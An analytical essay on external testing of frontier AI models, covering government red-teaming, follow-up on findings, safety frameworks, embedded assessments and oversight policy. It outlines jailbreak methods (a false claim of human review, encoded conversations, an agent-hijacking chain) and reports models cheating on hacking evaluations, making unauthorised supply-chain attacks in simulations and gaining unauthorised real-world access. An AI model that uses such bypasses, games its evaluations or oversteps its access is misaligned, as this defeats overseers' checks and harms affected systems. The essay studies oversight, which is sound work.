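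OpenAI and Anthropic published the most detailed accounts of joint testing on 12 September 2025, each describing its work with CAISI and UK AISI. Most of this work was red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two projects. In one, CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two security flaws and at first thought an attacker could do nothing with them. CAISI then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent. This let CAISI control the agent's computer remotely and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

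In the other project, UK AISI attacked the safeguards against the use of OpenAI's models for biological weapons and similar misuse. Between May and August 2025, OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, models without some of their guardrails, its internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that look for misuse. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, built special configurations in response to what the testers found, and met them about once a week. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI says some of them led it to fix the product, change how it enforces its policies, or train its filters further.

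Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). Anthropic gave the testers several early versions of the filters, the filters' scores as the testers worked, and models ranging from unprotected to fully protected. The testers found that they could get past an early version by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the content, and Anthropic patched that weakness. In response to a more sophisticated attack, which disguised harmful conversations by encoding them, the company restructured its safeguards instead of just blocking that method.

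Both companies clearly put in a good deal of work, but there is less evidence of their candour. Anthropic lists "documented vulnerabilities" among the material it shared, so it told the testers about at least some flaws it already knew of. OpenAI's list contains nothing so explicit, although the monitors' reasoning would have helped testers find weaknesses faster. OpenAI also acknowledges that UK AISI found some failures that would have been much harder for an attacker without such access to find.

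### Why these accounts need discounting

The parties wrote these accounts themselves. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that OpenAI and Anthropic gave it in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) refers readers to the companies' posts for the improvements, so most of what we know about the repairs comes from the companies. Neither company mentions refusing a request or withholding a known flaw, but we would hardly expect them to.

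Developers can also be candid about jailbreaks fairly easily. An attacker may find one that the testers miss, and the developer can often fix a jailbreak without delaying a release. The developer and the testers therefore want nearly the same thing, and in Crawford and Sobel's model, unpenalised talk is informative when that is true. A finding that a model was too dangerous to sell would cost the developer far more, and the 2025 accounts contain no such finding.

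It is also unclear how much the lack of penalties mattered. OpenAI would have wanted to fix the flaws in ChatGPT Agent even if CAISI could have fined it for them. Anthropic might have been slower to give a list of known vulnerabilities to an agency that could fine it, but there is no evidence on record either way.

### Bad results in 2026

Testing of GPT-5.5 in 2026 went less smoothly. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had provided. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the jailbreak took six hours to develop. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from verifying that the final version worked.

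The problem may have been an honest mistake. But checking a repair is much less work than finding the flaw, and a bank supervisor could have ordered another check, whereas UK AISI had to rely on OpenAI's willingness to arrange one.

Developers have so far tolerated some embarrassing publications. UK AISI reported in September 2026 that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other programs depend on) more often than OpenAI's earlier models. UK AISI has published results on named models since 2024, and developers have continued to work with it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it access to Mythos, a model the company was withholding from the public because of its hacking abilities. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United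 States with such access, and that it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

This is some evidence of candour, since a developer that wanted to hide bad results could have stopped supplying models. The evidence is weak, though, because stopping would have attracted attention and a finding that a model is alarmingly capable can work as advertising.

### How much access testers get

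Red-teaming projects that last for months are unusual. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside testers often get days rather than weeks with a model, and limited information that they frequently can't verify. UK AISI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic released that model in September 2025, the same month it published its account of close cooperation.

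Charnock and colleagues distinguish three depths of access to the model:

- Black-box: testers can send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning.
- Grey-box: they can also see some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words.
- White-box: they can examine all of the model's internal workings and retrain it.

Many testers get only black-box access, which makes it especially hard to rule out dangerous abilities. UK AISI found that letting AI agents use more computing power changed how capable they appeared, so a tester with a few days and a tight budget is likely to underestimate what the agents can do.

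Developers may limit access for reasons other than carelessness or secrecy. A tester who can retrain a model could misuse it or leak its design, and the developer's staff have to set up and supervise the work. Charnock and colleagues think safeguards from other industries could probably handle these risks. They also note that a long evaluation can interfere with a release schedule, and a commercial deadline may explain a five-day test better than secrecy does. In that case, the evidence supports the claim about effort more than the claim about candour, because developers face no penalty for allowing too little time.

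### What happened to 179 serious findings

The largest study of how developers respond to outside evaluations is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

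Casper and colleagues classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of those findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86 per cent, they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. To count, a response had to be a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company publicly attributed to the finding.

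The figure measures public follow-up, not what developers did. The study would have found about 25 responses whether developers had repaired all 179 problems and publicly credited the testers for one in seven, or had repaired only 25 and credited the testers every time. After CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI fixed the flaws within a day, but outsiders know about the fix only because OpenAI later wrote about it. A developer may prefer to repair a flaw quietly, because attackers can learn from an announcement where to look, and lawyers suing the company can use it to show when the company knew about the flaw.

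The study also offers little evidence of how developers behave during a test. Many of its reports come from academics and others who can test a public model without involving the developer, so the developer has no chance to disclose a known flaw or to neglect its part of the work. A missing response suggests at most that the developer put little effort into following up, or into telling anyone that it had.

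The study helps show how low the official stakes have been. Casper and colleagues found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and that only one case involved binding action. A developer looking at that record would conclude that a bad result may hurt its reputation but very rarely leads to binding action. Outside evaluations of AI have therefore had fewer official consequences than the ECB's tests, which led to higher capital requirements for several banks.

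### What developers write about themselves

Developers also publish safety documents, which are the nearest equivalent to the written submissions in a bank exercise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks in which 12 companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks, using 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

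Low scores alone are weak evidence about effort, because the field is young and the criteria come from industries with decades of experience. Stelling and colleagues therefore also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the 12 companies on each criterion. It would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The ECB had reasoned the same way about its climate test.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Best practice among the 12 |
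|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Measures to reduce risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest for governance, which requires the least new science. The median score for having a senior risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. These omissions are hard to attribute to inability, though it may well be why so few companies could say how they would measure the chance of losing control of a model.

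Besides lack of effort, a company may write vaguely to avoid being held to its word. Naming the person who can stop a release, for example, gives up some freedom. Phrases such as "as appropriate" are common in the frameworks, and several companies weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. Under California's SB 53, a developer can now be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which makes a precise promise riskier than a vague one. This resembles the problem with Cedar Bank, which a supervisor could penalise for admitting that its valuations were old.

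Stelling and colleagues graded the companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a company with careful staff would score badly if its document lacked detail, and a company could score well by writing a good document while doing little else.

System cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models, also have gaps. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68 per cent were internal. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and some received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* found that companies rarely tested a model both before and after adding safeguards. Readers need both results to tell what the safeguards achieve.

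Developers have sometimes volunteered much worse news than a low test score. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and Meta disclosed a similar incident. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, a 2026 *Science* article, credits the companies for this but points out that outsiders could not have discovered or verified what happened. The companies may have preferred to speak first in case the victims had noticed something, like pilots who report a mistake in case the FAA saw it. Even so, these disclosures are the best examples of AI developers admitting something that could seriously harm them.

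### Choosing the best score

A developer has a reason to game a test when a good score brings publicity. Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model there and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The site's operators disputed several of the paper's claims.

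Publishing only the best of many scores inflates the result even if no version is better than the others. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and luck moves each score up or down by about 10 points (one standard deviation). The best of the 27 scores will on average be about 20 points too high. A developer that publishes only that score reports it truthfully but omits the other 26. Charnock and colleagues argue that giving outsiders lasting access to the same model makes such selection harder, because they can repeat the test.

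Since then it has become clearer that a model can cheat without its developer telling it to. UK AISI reported in July 2026 finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game tests of whether they behave as intended. A developer could therefore submit a flattering result in good faith. The remedy is to examine more closely how the model got its score, since lowering the stakes would not help.

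### Testers inside the companies

In 2026 developers began letting outside testers work inside their offices, which makes the testers less dependent on what the company chooses to send. Private organisations, not governments, carry out most of these "embedded assessments", but the assessments show what deeper access can reveal.

| Assessment | Testers and time | A limit on the work |
|---|---|---|
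| Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents, March 2026 | One person from METR, three weeks | Covered only some of the monitoring |
| OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, July to August 2026 | METR and Redwood Research, six days on site | Could not query the model involved |
| OpenAI's alignment work, announced November 2026 | Six people from Apollo Research, four months | Free to discuss substance only with approved employees |

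METR and Redwood Research are non-profit AI safety organisations. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found several vulnerabilities at Anthropic that the company didn't know about and so could not have disclosed, however candid it was. The OpenAI investigation was more constrained. The testers had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material to review that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

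In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo's assessment involves six people over four months, or roughly 100 person-weeks, compared with three person-weeks at Anthropic in March. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception.

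Critics thought the terms fell short of the promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee without prior approval approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

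*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation of one of the terms, which is that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. When it does, readers know that there was something to confirm, which makes it harder for a company to pass off bad news as ignorance, as firms can in Dye's model. The rule does less good if employees say little in the first place because they know their words may lead to a formal request.

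Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that the right to explain the conditions of its work is an essential part of the agreement. That right would have made the 2025 accounts by OpenAI and Anthropic much easier to interpret.

### Duties to grant access and respond

Casper and colleagues want formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up, modelled on the oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. A duty to grant access would stop a developer from limiting access to five days because of a launch date. If the rules included verification, a duty to respond would have obliged OpenAI to arrange a final check of GPT-5.5.

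The effect on candour is less certain. Suppose a developer knows of a flaw that would cost $2 million to repair and would prefer to leave it alone, but a new law makes developers repair any flaw that testers know about. Telling the testers would then cost the developer $2 million. If the testers have a 30 per cent chance of finding the flaw themselves, keeping quiet would cost only $600,000 on average, so the law gives the developer a $1.4 million incentive to say nothing. Offsetting that incentive would take an extra penalty for concealment of about $4.7 million, and the authorities would have to be able to prove that the developer knew of the flaw.

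The problem doesn't arise for flaws the developer would have fixed anyway, which probably include most jailbreaks. It is worst for flaws that are expensive to fix, such as one that would require months of retraining. A duty to respond does at least penalise neglect rather than the bad result, as the third view recommends.

A gentler measure is to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix findings before assessors publish them. Software companies have long asked the same of people who find security flaws. A delay makes admitting a flaw less damaging, because the public learns of the flaw and the repair together, and a fixed deadline keeps pressure on the developer to fix it. Without a deadline, a developer could use the delay to keep the finding from the public.

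### Auditors and what they would audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for independent auditors on the grounds that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate, and that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food. Illinois will require large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its law.

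Auditing should increase effort, at least on whatever the auditor checks. That effort may be narrow, like the hiring that stress tests prompted at American banks. Auditing a developer against its own framework gives the developer another reason to keep that framework vague.

Cotra's more basic objection is that the science isn't ready for auditing. Companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, she argues, and there is no agreed way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. On this view, companies should first publish their evidence so that others can work out what the standards should be. Publishing would require more candour than an audit, since a company can satisfy an auditor in private. It would also expose the most open companies to the most criticism, unless all of them had to publish the same things.

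Auditors' independence also depends on who pays them. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to keep editorial control, have no other significant business with the developer and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Goodfire's possible ties to OpenAI illustrate the problem. Mowshowitz thinks its assessment looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests non-profit auditors funded by companies, governments and donors, so that no single funder could close one down. They would receive each model at least a week before release and commit to publishing the results at launch. Publishing at launch would prevent a developer from choosing its best score,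 but the one-week minimum is only about as long as testers got with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Permanent assessors or continued goodwill

In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues recommend that outsiders work continuously inside companies and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Serious problems would go to its board and, if it still did nothing, to a government body. Casper co-wrote both this paper and the January paper on access, so the three works should not count as independent support for closer scrutiny.

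Permanent assessors would raise the chance of discovery, which did more than leniency alone to get American factories to confess. They would also notice if a company gave the work to one junior analyst for a week. But employees might become guarded or hold sensitive discussions where the assessors aren't present. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers fear assessors will discover improprieties that could damage their reputation or lead to lawsuits. They propose agreeing in advance on how to handle publication, redaction and legal demands for documents. This would reduce the fear but not remove it, because a court can still order the company to hand over what the assessors wrote.

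Developers generally prefer testing to stay voluntary, or at least flexible. *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, supports outside assessments "where appropriate", and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) offers the company's experience as a basis for emerging standards. Flexibility is useful while methods are changing. In 2025, for example, it let UK AISI and OpenAI repeatedly attack and repair safeguards without waiting for new rules. But in a voluntary system, developers are most candid about problems they already want solved, and they decide how much time testers have. Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister who founded UK AISI, told The Star that companies can't be left to assess themselves.

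Some critics would abandon this approach. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluations leave the public to prove that a model is dangerous, when the developer should have to prove that it is safe. Reversing the burden would greatly increase developers' effort, like the charge on unproven firms in the earlier illustration. But a developer that couldn't sell a model without proof of safety would have an equally strong reason to hide evidence of danger. Testers also can't yet certify that a model is safe, as UK AISI admits about its own evaluations.

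*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) suggests two measures that do not depend on the developer's goodwill. One is a legal safe harbour for outside evaluators, so that a company can't sue people who test its models in good faith. More people would then look for flaws, and a developer that hid one would be more likely to be caught. The other is protection for whistleblowers, since employees often know what a company has left out of a submission. A company might respond by telling fewer employees about its problems, but some would have to know in order to fix them.
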